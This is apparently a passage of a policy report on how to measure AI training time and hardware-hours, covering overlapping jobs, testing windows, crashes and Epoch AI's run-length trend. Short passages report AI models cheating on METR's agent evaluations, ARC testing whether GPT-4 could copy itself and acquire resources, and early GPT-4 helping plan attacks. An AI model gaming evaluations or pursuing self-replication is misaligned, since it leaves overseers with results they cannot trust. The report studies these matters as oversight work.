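Rules about which operations within a job count as training compute don't apply to hardware-hours. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both exclude this repeated arithmetic from training compute because it doesn't make the model more capable. Recalculating all the intermediate results would add about a third to the operations in a training step. The chips spend time on those operations, so hardware-hours include them. Anyone who converts the hours into compute under these rules needs a utilisation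 figure that excludes the repeated work.

The three documents give very little guidance on continuous time. The Commission's formula for compute includes a duration, but this is only the time the chips were in use, so a two-week pause adds two weeks to the continuous time without changing the compute. The lifecycle rule supplies a possible start date. The rest of the guidelines on compute only help a developer decide which jobs to add up, and continuous time can't be calculated by adding up the days each job took.

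If a developer runs experiments for two models on one cluster from January to March, it can assign 60% of the chip hours to one model and 40% to the other. It can't divide the 90 days the same way, because both projects lasted the whole period. Splitting them into 54 and 36 days would understate how long each project took, while counting the full 90 for each model gives a total of 180 days, twice the time that passed.

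Abandoned runs raise the same difficulty. A failed run that used 500,000 GPU-hours adds 500,000 to a broad total whenever it took place. It may have added no days to continuous time if it ran alongside the successful run, or a month if the developer had to wait for it to fail before trying again. Continuous time depends only on the chosen start and end dates, so the developer can't subtract a failed run that falls between them.

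### Gaming and shared research

Casper and colleagues argue for broad counting mainly because narrow rules are easy to game. A developer that benefits from a small number will move work out of the categories that count. This incentive is clear for compute, since passing 10²⁵ FLOP brings legal duties in the EU, but it is weaker for duration. A developer earns the same point on the transparency index for reporting 30 days as for 300, and no duty under the AI Act depends on how long training took. The remaining incentive is publicity, because a company may want investors and customers to think that it builds models cheaply and quickly. Their only company example is DeepSeek's budget, a number that others repeated without mentioning its limits. It doesn't show that anyone chose an accounting method to avoid a rule.

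The practical objection to broad counting is that much of a developer's research serves several models, and there is no correct way to divide it among them. Suppose a company spends 6 million GPU-hours on shared research and then trains three models, with final runs of 1, 2 and 3 million hours. The smallest model's total could be 2 million hours if the research is divided in proportion to the final runs, 3 million if it is divided equally, or 7 million if all of it is charged to every model. A company that wanted a low total for that model would choose the first method. Broad counting can therefore be gamed too, and the choice is harder to see because readers can't tell from the total alone which method produced it.

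This objection is a good reason not to assign general research to one model, but it does not justify leaving out a failed attempt at the model itself, a search for its settings or a teacher model built only for it. Companies already track chip use for other reasons. Microsoft described training compute as "readily trackable" in the same paper in which it called synthetic data impossible to isolate.

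Casper and colleagues accept that shared research is a grey area, and they would require developers to provide an itemised report that describes each activity, explains any estimates or exemptions and shows the calculation. For hardware-hours, the report would have one line for the final training run and separate lines for abandoned attempts, searches, synthetic data, teacher models and the inherited base. Shared research could appear as a single company-wide total, listed with the models it served but not divided among them. For continuous time, the developer would give the start and end dates of each stage, so that readers could see which stages overlapped and count from whichever date suits their question.

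Such a report would reveal a lot about how a company builds its models. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that sending sensitive details even to a regulator involves paperwork and a security risk, and publishing those details would expose them more widely. A developer that won't publish the full report can still publish the final run's hours and dates, say what those figures exclude, and give the rest to the AI Office if it asks.

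## Whether evaluation and red-teaming count as development

A developer measuring how long a model took to build could stop counting at the last training step, on the day it settles on the final weights, or at release. Much of the time between the last training step and release goes to testing, so the choice of end date largely determines whether testing counts as development.

Training software logs the last training step. Developers may choose the final weights a few days later, after comparing several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The non-profit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, received a checkpoint of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 7 November 2025 and learned four days later that it would be the final one. Release can come months after the weights are final, and its date may depend on things unrelated to the weights,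 such as marketing plans or government approval.

### Which tests can change the model

Developers test a model at several points, and the results can't always affect the weights.

| Testing | Can it change the released weights? | Days it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during training | Yes | Usually none, because training continues |
| Red-teaming that leads to retraining | Yes | The time between rounds of training |
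| Testing of finished weights | No, unless a serious fault reopens training | All days after the final weights, if the count runs to release |
| Outside or government testing before release | Only if the developer acts on the findings by retraining | The same, plus any waiting |

GPT-4 went through all of these except government testing, for which there is no public record. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes automated tests that compared checkpoints during training. From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe early versions. It used their findings to guide further work, including training the model to refuse requests for illicit advice, and then tested again. That kind of red-teaming is hard to separate from post-training, because the released weights depend on what the testers found.

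Tests of finished weights can still change the product. OpenAI trained classifiers, separate programs that flag harmful content, and added them to its monitoring of GPT-4, which made the service safer without altering the model. But if a late test finds a fault and the developer retrains the model, the tested weights weren't final. Developers can therefore reliably tell which tests were run on the final weights only after the model is released.

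Outside testers rarely work directly with a model's weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether several early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources. ARC could not fine-tune these versions and had no access to the one OpenAI released.

If the development period ends when the weights are final, it includes every test that shaped them, and the developer doesn't have to prove what each test was for. The only dispute is whether to count tests run after that date.

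### One project, four durations

Suppose a developer takes these steps to build and test a model:

| Stage | Days of the project | Chips | Hardware-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1 to 90 | 10,000 | 21.6 million |
| Post-training | 91 to 120 | 2,000 | 1.44 million |
| Internal testing | 106 to 150 | 500 | 540,000 |
| Outside testing | 151 to 180 | 100 | 72,000 |

Internal testing lasts 45 days, but 15 of them overlap with post-training, so it extends the project by only 30. The developer could report any of four durations:

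| Work included | Continuous time | Hardware-hours | Average chip count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 90 days | 21.6 million | 10,000 |
| Pre-training and post-training | 120 days | 23.04 million | 8,000 |
| The same, plus internal testing | 150 days | 23.58 million | 6,550 |
| The same, plus outside testing | 180 days | 23.65 million | 5,475 |

Continuous time doubles from the narrowest scope to the widest, while hardware-hours rise by 9.5%. Testing alone adds 50% to the 120 days of training but only 2.7% to the hardware-hours. A reader who doesn't know the scope could therefore badly misjudge the continuous time but still estimate the hardware-hours well.

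This is because testing here uses few chips. The developer uses an average of 300 after day 120, against 8,000 during training. Testing would raise continuous time and hardware-hours by the same percentage only if it used 8,000 chips for the whole 60 days.

This comparison assumes that the developer hands its large cluster to another project when training ends, and that the count starts with pre-training. If the developer kept all 10,000 chips reserved for this model during the last 60 days, they would add about 14 million hours, even if most of them sat idle. For a developer that begins with an existing base model and counts only its own work, including testing triples the continuous time, from 30 days to 90, and raises the hardware-hours by 43%, from 1.44 million to 2.05 million. Leaving out testing still distorts the continuous time more than the hardware-hours, but the error in the hours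 is no longer small.

### Are agent evaluations changing this?

Many evaluations now test models as agents, which work through a long task with software tools instead of answering a single question. One attempt can take hours and use millions of tokens, so the 500 chips in the example might be too few.

Three papers from 2026 report the cost of building or running benchmarks. *Proof of Time*, which tests how well models judge scientific ideas, cost $11,364 to develop. It also found that when agents could send more messages, their token use often grew faster than the message limit. *EarlyEval*, using figures from a public leaderboard, reports that one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software problems involving images, cost over $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. In *Video2World*, coding agents build interactive simulations from videos. Running nine methods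 on all 222 tasks costs about $9,700 in fees to model providers, and scoring the results takes 286 GPU-hours on Nvidia's L40S, a cheaper chip than the H100.

Those 286 hours leave out the computing by the agents themselves, which runs on the providers' chips and shows up only in the fees. A rough way to include it is to ask how many H100-hours the same money would rent at $2 an hour:

| Evaluation | Fees | H100-hours for the same money |
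|---|---|---|
| One pass of SWE-bench Multimodal, costliest model | $2,200 | 1,100 |
| All nine methods in *Video2World* | $9,700 | 4,850 |
| *Proof of Time*, whole project | $11,364 | 5,700 |

The true numbers are probably lower, since providers' prices usually cover more than chips. Even the largest estimate is about 0.02% of the 23.04 million hours of training in the example.

A second estimate comes from METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest budget in any of its evaluations, and checked 385 attempts for cheating. Those attempts used at most 12.3 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but if each token passes through a trillion parameters, at two operations per parameter, on H100s running at only 10% of their peak speed, the attempts would take about 68,000 H100-hours, or 0.3% of the training hours in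 the example. This estimate is probably also too high, because agents resend much of the same text at every step, and providers can store and reuse their earlier processing of it. In *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), an evaluation of eight agents, about 1.4 billion of the 2.2 billion input tokens were reused in this way.

A large developer could still spend far more on evaluation. Adding 10% to the training hours in the example would take about 2.3 million H100-hours, or $4.6 million, which would pay for roughly 2,100 benchmark passes at $2,200 each. Running 20 such benchmarks five times on each of 20 checkpoints would take 2,000 passes. That is a lot of testing, but plausible for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Most of it would happen during training, when there are 20 checkpoints to compare.

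So agent evaluations are increasing hardware-hours, though the public figures don't suggest that these evaluations have closed the gap. Those figures come from academic benchmarks and one outside tester. Developers' internal testing could be much larger.

Agent evaluations also don't have to take many days. *Video2World* needs 1,044 hours of agent time, which would take more than six weeks if the agents worked one after another but less than half a day with 100 running at once. It is harder to add human reviewers. When software flagged 27 of METR's 385 attempts as possible cheating, staff reviewed all 27 and decided that 14 were real. Such judgements can greatly change the result of an evaluation. METR (2026) estimated the length of software task that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours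 if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement, and more chips wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating.

### The arguments for and against counting testing

The best reason to count testing as development is that it shapes the model people eventually use. OpenAI's early GPT-4 was more willing than the released version to help plan attacks or find websites selling illegal goods, and the difference came from months of testing and correction. A figure that left out those months would measure only the time taken to build the early version, which was never sold.

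Including testing might also discourage companies from rushing it. If the developer in the example cut its testing after training from 60 days to six, its training time would still be 120 days, and a reader who saw only that figure would not notice the cut.

However, a total that includes testing makes careful developers look slow. The developer reports 180 days if it tests for 60 days and 126 days if it tests for six. Investors or customers who see a short build time as a sign of skill would prefer the company that tested less.

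A total that runs to release also includes waiting time. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported at the end of June 2026 that GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. Such a wait matters to anyone who wants to know when a model will be available, but it isn't part of the time taken to build it.

Including evaluation and red-teaming in the headline figure is the weaker choice. A period that ends with the final weights already covers any tests that led to retraining. Extending it wouldn't show whether testing was rushed, because a total of 126 days could be 120 days of training and six of testing, or 66 of training and 60 of testing. Readers can tell only if the developer reports testing time separately, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* doesn't require.

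### The exemption for work that only reduces risk

Casper and colleagues, whose principles favour broad counting, define development as curating data, training models, building the software around them and testing the result. But they let developers leave out of the count any activity whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, as long as it doesn't make the model more capable as a side effect. Their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks.

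The exemption exists so that compute thresholds in AI safety laws don't discourage safety testing. Suppose a law applies to models built with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer has used 9.9 × 10²⁴. If safety tests counted, tests using another 2% of that compute would bring the model under the law, and the developer could avoid this by skipping them.

In practice, few developers would face that choice. All the testing in the worked example adds 2.7% to the hardware-hours, so it could only affect a model already very close to the threshold. The European Commission's 30% error margin for compute estimates is more than ten times as large. The exemption may matter more for safety training, or if agent evaluations come to need many more hardware-hours.

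It is harder to prove that work only reduces risk. A test of whether a model can break into computer systems helps a developer decide which safeguards it needs, but the results also show engineers where the model is weak at programming. To claim the exemption honestly, the developer would have to show that nobody used the results to improve those skills, which is hard to document. Casper and colleagues also warn of "safetywashing", in which companies present work on capabilities as work on safety.

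OpenAI treated GPT-4's tendency to make things up as a safety problem and trained the model to do it less. On one internal evaluation of this, the released version scored 19 percentage points higher than OpenAI's previous model. But a model that makes fewer false statements is also a better product, so this training probably fails the requirement of having no effect on capabilities. Training the model to refuse requests for illicit advice is much more likely to meet it.

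An auditor could check an exemption in the developer's itemised report by finding out who received the test results and searching the logs of later training jobs for use of the test material. An exemption for outside testing is easier to defend when the testers can't fine-tune the model and the weights they test no longer change.

The exemption applies to cost and compute. As with abandoned runs, a developer can subtract the chip-hours used by a national security test, but can't subtract the days it took if other work was going on at the same time.

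### GPT-4's seven months

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022". It released the model on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later, depending on which day in August training ended. People often describe this gap as a long period of safety testing.

Much of this period was spent on more training. OpenAI wrote in the same document that it had been "iteratively improving the model" since August, and it had fine-tuned the released version to make it more helpful and less harmful. That version also handled longer texts and solved problems better than the ones ARC had tested. Fortune (2023) described the period as six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. "Finished training" therefore most likely refers to pre-training.

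OpenAI never published the date of the final weights. It red-teamed the launch version internally on 10 March, four days before release, and had tested similar versions in the preceding weeks or months. The gap between final weights and release could have been anything from a few days to several months. Ending the count in August would leave out work that changed the model, while ending it at the March release would include any time OpenAI spent waiting.

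Competition may also explain some of the delay. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions partly because it was concerned about a race between AI companies. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the pressure to race. If OpenAI had waited without changing the weights, the same model would have taken nearly twice as long to release.

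### Did OpenAI cut its testing from months to days?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story, says the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. Many outlets repeated these figures, but they all come from the Financial Times article.

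The comparison exaggerates the change, because OpenAI spent GPT-4's six months on fine-tuning as well as testing. An individual tester's access is also shorter than a company's whole testing programme. METR had 15 days with o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini according to OpenAI, or three weeks according to METR. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's collection of public statements about how long outsiders had to test, quotes both figures.

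Windows Central relays a claim that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months of testing. If that is right, a week-long test could have missed them. Testers in 2022 had to invent many of their methods, though, while today's testers can reuse existing tasks from the first day, so a shorter test isn't necessarily worse. Still, several of the people who spoke to the Financial Times said that testing had become less thorough.

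### How long outside testers get

The collection by miclchen covers only models for which someone disclosed a duration, so it may not be typical of the industry. An AI model did the research and the author checked parts of it. These are its main entries for 2025 and 2026:

| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
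| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

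Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Only GPT-5 comes close. METR received access four weeks (20 business days) before the release and worked on the evaluation for about three of those weeks. The table shows no clear trend, partly because the testers were looking for different things.

Evaluators may not have enough time to reach a conclusion before a model is released. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before Anthropic released the model. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

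Even these windows overstate the time that testers spend on the model the public will use. METR describes its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as taking two weeks, and its log gives the dates:

- On 4 November METR received an early checkpoint.
- On 7 November it received another, which OpenAI declared final on 11 November.
- On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests.
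- On 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected nearly all its published results after the warning on 12 November, two days before the preliminary report and a week before the 19 November publication date listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The project can fairly be described as "two weeks of outside testing", but METR had a working copy of the final model for less time than that.

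Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards before release. OpenAI said its own outside red-teaming had confirmed that the configuration worked.

Testing can continue after release. Red-teamers tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI launched it on 13 May. Counting the whole red-teaming period as development would extend the model's development about six weeks past its launch.

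### Government access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary framework for AI models with advanced hacking abilities (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".

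The 30 days come before the release to partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does, and the order does not say how long that stage lasts. Government access could therefore add more than 30 days to the time before public release, or none if it overlaps with the developer's own testing. Law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for this access.

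*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that an earlier draft of the order, from May, allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. If the outside testing in the worked example lasted 90 days instead of 30, continuous time would rise from 180 days to 240 and hardware-hours would rise by 0.6%.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) argues that it has created a licensing system in practice. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration finalised its testing framework in August without publishing it. Outsiders who see a two-month gap before a release can't tell how much of it was spent on government testing unless the developer tells them.

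Events that summer also made release dates less precise. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, said it was still testing during that period. Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and had to suspend them three days later, after what Paul, Weiss (2026) describes as a Commerce Department directive citing national security. The models returned on 1 July. A developer in that position could give either the original June date or 1 July as the release date, a difference of about three weeks.

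### Reporting training and testing separately

A developer can avoid most of these problems by reporting the training time, up to the final weights, separately from the time between the final weights and release. In the worked example, these are 120 days and 60 days. A careful company and a hasty one with the same training schedule would both report 120 days of training, and the second figure would show how much longer the careful company took before release.

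The second period is still an imperfect measure of testing because it includes waiting and excludes the 15 days of internal testing during post-training. A developer that did nearly all its testing before the final weights would appear to have rushed, even if it had found and fixed more problems that way.

The gap between the last change to a model's weights and its release is also easy to distort. If a developer tests a model for two months, makes one small adjustment to the weights and releases it a week later, the reported gap is one week. Conversely, a developer could leave finished weights untouched for two months and let readers assume it was testing them.

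Adding the dates of the tests, and the version tested, deals with both cases. If the project in the example began on 1 January 2026, the developer could write:

> Training ran from 1 January to 30 April 2026 (120 days) and produced the final weights. We tested checkpoints and then the final weights from 16 April to 30 May. Outside testers had the final weights from 31 May to 29 June. We released the model to the public on 29 June, 60 days after training ended. Testing used 612,000 GPU-hours, which we exclude from our training total.

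## Measuring continuous time

Once the scope is settled, continuous time is a single subtraction, the end time minus the start time. Developers can still get it wrong by relying on memory, dropping the pauses or adding up stages that overlapped. A safe procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a start and a stop that software records automatically, such as the first pre-training step whose changes survive in the released weights and the last post-training step.
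2. Take both times from the training log, and publish the dates along with the number of days.
3. Subtract, leaving in crashes, repeated work and pauses. List any pause longer than a day, with its length and the reason for it.
4. If stages overlapped, subtract the earliest start from the latest stop instead of adding up the stages.

The fourth step follows a rule from speed testing. In draft rules for scientific models, MLCommons (2021), an industry consortium, defined the time for several overlapping training jobs as the latest stop minus the earliest start. Suppose a developer trains one model from 1 to 28 June and a second from 10 to 30 June, then merges them. The two jobs add up to 49 days, but the rule gives 30, the number of days that passed. The rule also counts idle gaps, which is correct for continuous time. If the second model had trained in August, the total would include all of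 July.

### Crashes and restarts

Large training runs crash often. Thousands of chips work in lockstep, so one faulty chip can stop them all. Software or staff then have to notice the fault, replace the machine, reload the last checkpoint and repeat every step since. *PHOENIX* (2026), a proposal for faster recovery, gives the time spent repeating work as R × t, where R is the number of steps since the last checkpoint and t is the time per step. Developers typically save a checkpoint every 30 minutes, according to *FFTrainer* (2025), so a crash loses about 15 minutes of training on average, and restarting takes more time.

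Meta published the best-known record of such crashes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers a 54-day period of pre-training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. The job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned, for things like firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, it spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. If the 90% applies to the same 54 days, each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average.

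Those 54 days are a logged period within a longer run. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a smaller cluster by the Korean software company Lablup, mistakenly refers to "the 54-day pretraining of the Llama 3 405B model". Epoch AI lists the model's training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each of Meta's chips performed about 400 trillion operations per second on the full cluster. At that speed, 16,384 chips would need 67 days even without interruptions, and Meta used only 8,192 for part of the run. Epoch AI's table gives the length of the run as 89 days.

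A training run can appear in logs as many separate sessions. Lablup's logs from training Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s in late 2025 contain 224 multi-machine training sessions over 73 days. Adding up the session lengths would leave out the time between sessions. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted the job by hand.

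Lablup counted 17 failures in 55 days, or about one per 4.5 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip in the cluster for one year). Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one per six chip-years. The two companies counted slightly different things, but the rates are close, so Meta's run probably stopped far more often mainly because it used far more chips. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure roughly every half hour.

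Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, breaks down the lost time for a recent run. The company pre-trained Beam, a model with openly available weights, on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Three durations are possible for that one stage:

| What the developer counts | Days |
|---|---|
| All the time that passed | 21.9 |
| The same, minus time when the cluster did other work | 20.2 |
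| Only the steps that survive in the final model | 16.9 |

The first figure is the continuous time. The last comes from what Reflection AI calls goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps that the final model retains, which was 77.0%. Of the five days lost, 1.7 went to other uses of the cluster. The remaining 3.3 days average about 47 minutes for each of 103 recoveries. The median restart took under 10 minutes, so most of that time probably went to repeated training and a few much longer outages.

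Even 16.9 days overstates the productive time, because Reflection AI counted the slow period after each restart as productive. Training took a median of 34 minutes after a restart to get back to 90% of its normal efficiency.

A percentage of productive time is useful alongside the continuous time if the developer explains how it is calculated. *LayerCheck* (2026) divides training time by the sum of training, checkpointing and recovery time. This formula leaves out time when the cluster is lent to another project, so Beam would score about 83% instead of 77%.

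### Pauses and changes of cluster size

Continuous time includes deliberate pauses because everyone waiting for the model waits through them too. Reflection AI set a good example with its 1.7 days of pauses by reporting both the full 21.9 days and the effective 20.2. Readers could not have worked out the full time if the company had published only the effective time.

Changing the number of chips doesn't restart the count of continuous time, as long as training continues from the same weights. Reflection AI trained Beam with reinforcement learning for about four weeks on roughly 10,500 GPUs. During that time it resized the part of the cluster that updated the model's weights, using five configurations in all, but it lost no training progress, so the whole period counts as one stage.

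Adding chips partway through training changes the average chip count. If a developer trains for 30 days on 8,192 chips and then 60 days on 16,384, the average over the 90 days is about 13,650. Multiplying 90 days by 16,384 would overestimate the hardware-hours by 20%.

### OpenAI Five, a run that changed as it went

The longest run in Epoch AI's table, at 296 days, is that of OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, which matches the table's figure. But it also reports that OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions.

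Both numbers are correct. The continuous time is 296 days, of which 116 did not count as training. Ending the count at the championship match on 13 April would give 287 days.

It is less obvious that this was one run, because both the game's rules and the model kept changing. OpenAI's engineers performed what they called "surgery" over twenty times, converting the trained network to a new design or a new version of the game while keeping its skill. Some of these changes enlarged the network. The rule of counting from the first step whose changes survive still applies, because each version retained what the previous one had learned. A developer reporting such a run should say how often it changed the model, since 296 days of training with repeated changes is different from the same period on a fixed plan.

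OpenAI then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games after using about 20% as much compute. Berner and colleagues say that Rerun took two months, but the dates they give, 18 May to 12 June 2019, are 25 days apart.

The paper's compute figures fit two months better than 25 days. OpenAI Five averaged about 4.3 petaflops (quadrillions of operations per second) over its 180 days, using between one and three times as many machines as Rerun, so Rerun should have averaged at most 4.3. Rerun's total compute works out to an average of 2.5 petaflops over 60 days, or 6 over 25 days. The dates are therefore probably wrong, and nobody could have noticed if the paper had given only the dates or only the duration.

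### A stricter clock for a narrower task

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) defines exactly when timing starts and stops in MLPerf Training, a benchmark that companies use to compare computer systems. The clock starts when the system first touches any training or validation data. It stops when the model reaches a set quality on the validation data, which was 74.9% accuracy for one image-recognition task.

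Three things stay off the clock:

- starting up the system, including any checks on the machines;
- up to 20 minutes for creating the model, which covers preparing its code to run efficiently;
- converting the data to another file format, provided that no processing that belongs in training moves into this step.

Training time varies between runs of the same model because training involves chance, such as random starting weights. Companies submitting results to MLPerf therefore run each image task five times and other tasks ten times. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest results and averages the rest. Companies must also submit time-stamped log files, which anyone can read.

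Frontier developers can copy the recorded start event and the public log, but not the stopping rule, because a new model has no agreed quality target. Nobody trains a frontier model ten times to get an average, either.

MLPerf's exclusions don't carry over well to long runs either. It leaves out start-up time because that varies with how busy and how carefully managed a cluster is, and because some benchmark runs last only minutes. A long run starts up again after every crash. At the median of 9.7 minutes each, Beam's 103 recoveries took about 17 hours. The first start can also be slow. Lablup reports that a data-loading problem on Solar Open once stretched start-up to over eight hours, so timing from the first touch of data would have given a noticeably longer figure than timing from the first training step.

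The benchmark also gives a measured example of trading chip hours for calendar time. Using more chips efficiently usually means processing a larger batch of examples between updates to the weights. When the batch grew from about 4,000 images to 16,000, the image-recognition model needed 30% more computation to reach the same accuracy. A large system could still finish sooner but used more chip time in total.

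MLPerf version 6.0 added a pre-training task using DeepSeek-V3, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*. A result on that task measures how quickly a computer system reaches the benchmark's target, not how long DeepSeek took to build V3. MLPerf times and development times are easy to confuse now that the benchmark includes well-known models.

### Are training runs getting longer?

Epoch AI has published two trends in training time. Across about 180 notable models since 2010, training time grew by a factor of 1.2 a year, doubling roughly every four years. This sample includes vision, game and biology models but excludes fine-tuned models. Across 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by compute at release, training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling about every two years.

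Many of the durations are estimates. OpenAI has never published a duration for GPT-4, so the 95 days in the table must be an outside calculation. Nine entries are exactly 30 days and five are exactly 60, which suggests that someone converted "a month" or "two months" into days.

The table lists 272 days for DreamerV3, a game-playing system from 2023, but this may not be calendar time. The system's total compute of 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP averages 9 trillion operations per second over 272 days, which a single GPU can supply. Either one chip ran for nine months or, as seems more likely, the 272 days are chip time added up over several chips or runs.

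Rough rounding shouldn't matter much in a trend that runs from hours to months. A gradual change in scope would matter more. If older entries cover only pre-training while newer ones include post-training, some of the apparent growth comes from counting the extra stage.

There is little recent data to check the trend against. The longer table ends in July 2025 and has only three models from that year. Beam's pre-training took 21.9 days, two further stages that extended it to longer texts together took 3.9 days, and reinforcement learning took about four weeks. This adds up to roughly 54 days, excluding any gaps between stages and the rest of post-training. By the usual approximation, Beam's pre-training used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than Falcon-180B, which took 180 days in 2023.

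Beam is too small to be one of the five largest models of its day, so it doesn't refute the faster trend. But its reinforcement learning lasted longer than its pre-training, so a table that recorded only pre-training would omit more than half of the time Reflection AI spent training it.

### The longest run worth doing

Epoch AI's limit of about nine months comes from a short calculation in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). The calculation assumes that a developer has a fixed budget and deadline, and that it buys its chips and settles its training method on the day it starts. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to run, but it also means using older chips and methods.

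Let g be the rate at which waiting improves what the developer can buy, so that a year's wait multiplies the useful computation per dollar by e^g. A run that starts L years before the deadline has L years to work, with chips and methods that are worse by a factor of e^(−gL) than those on sale at the end. Its total yield is therefore proportional to:

**L × e^(−gL)**

The slope of this curve is e^(−gL) × (1 − gL), which is positive while L is less than 1/g and negative afterwards. The best length is therefore **L = 1/g**.

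Epoch AI's 2025 update uses algorithms that improve threefold a year and hardware whose performance per dollar improves 1.35 times. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and 1/1.40 of a year is about 8.6 months. Putting other lengths into the formula shows how much a developer loses by missing the best one:

| Length of run | Yield compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
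| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Yield changes very little near its peak. A developer that trains for a full year gives up only 6% of the possible yield, so the calculation is a good reason not to train for two years but a weak reason not to train for ten months. Training times may gradually exceed the limit without developers losing much yield.

The best length for a training run also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's range is twofold to sixfold a year, and raising that rate alone from the low end to the high end shortens the best length from 12.1 months to 5.7. The original 2022 calculation used a much slower rate, about 1.7 times a year, and gave 1.2 years. Epoch AI estimates that training times will reach the limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

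Hardware-hours can't show how close a run is to the limit, because 100 million GPU-hours could be 8.6 months on about 16,000 chips or six weeks on about 100,000.

### Objections to the limit

The calculation assumes that a developer buys all its chips at the start, but developers can add chips during a run. Epoch AI acknowledged this in 2025 and therefore left growing budgets out of its main estimate. It still included hardware progress, because a developer must choose between buying chips now and waiting for better ones.

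That reply was incomplete. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added the case in which a developer keeps buying chips as its budget grows but can't change its training method mid-run. With their 2022 growth rates, the best run length is 10.2 months, shorter than the 1.2 years they found without budget growth. Every chip added later has to run the old method, so the faster the budget grows, the greater the disadvantage of starting early. With the 2025 rates for algorithms and hardware and the original budget growth, the same equation gives about 6.6 months. Allowing for extra chips therefore shortens the limit, as long as the method stays fixed.

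The more serious question is whether the training method stays fixed during a run. Sevilla and colleagues accept that a developer can save a partly trained model and continue on new hardware, but they assume that the method is more or less settled at the start. If developers could adopt every new method mid-run, hardware progress would be the only reason to delay starting, and the best length for a run would rise to more than three years.

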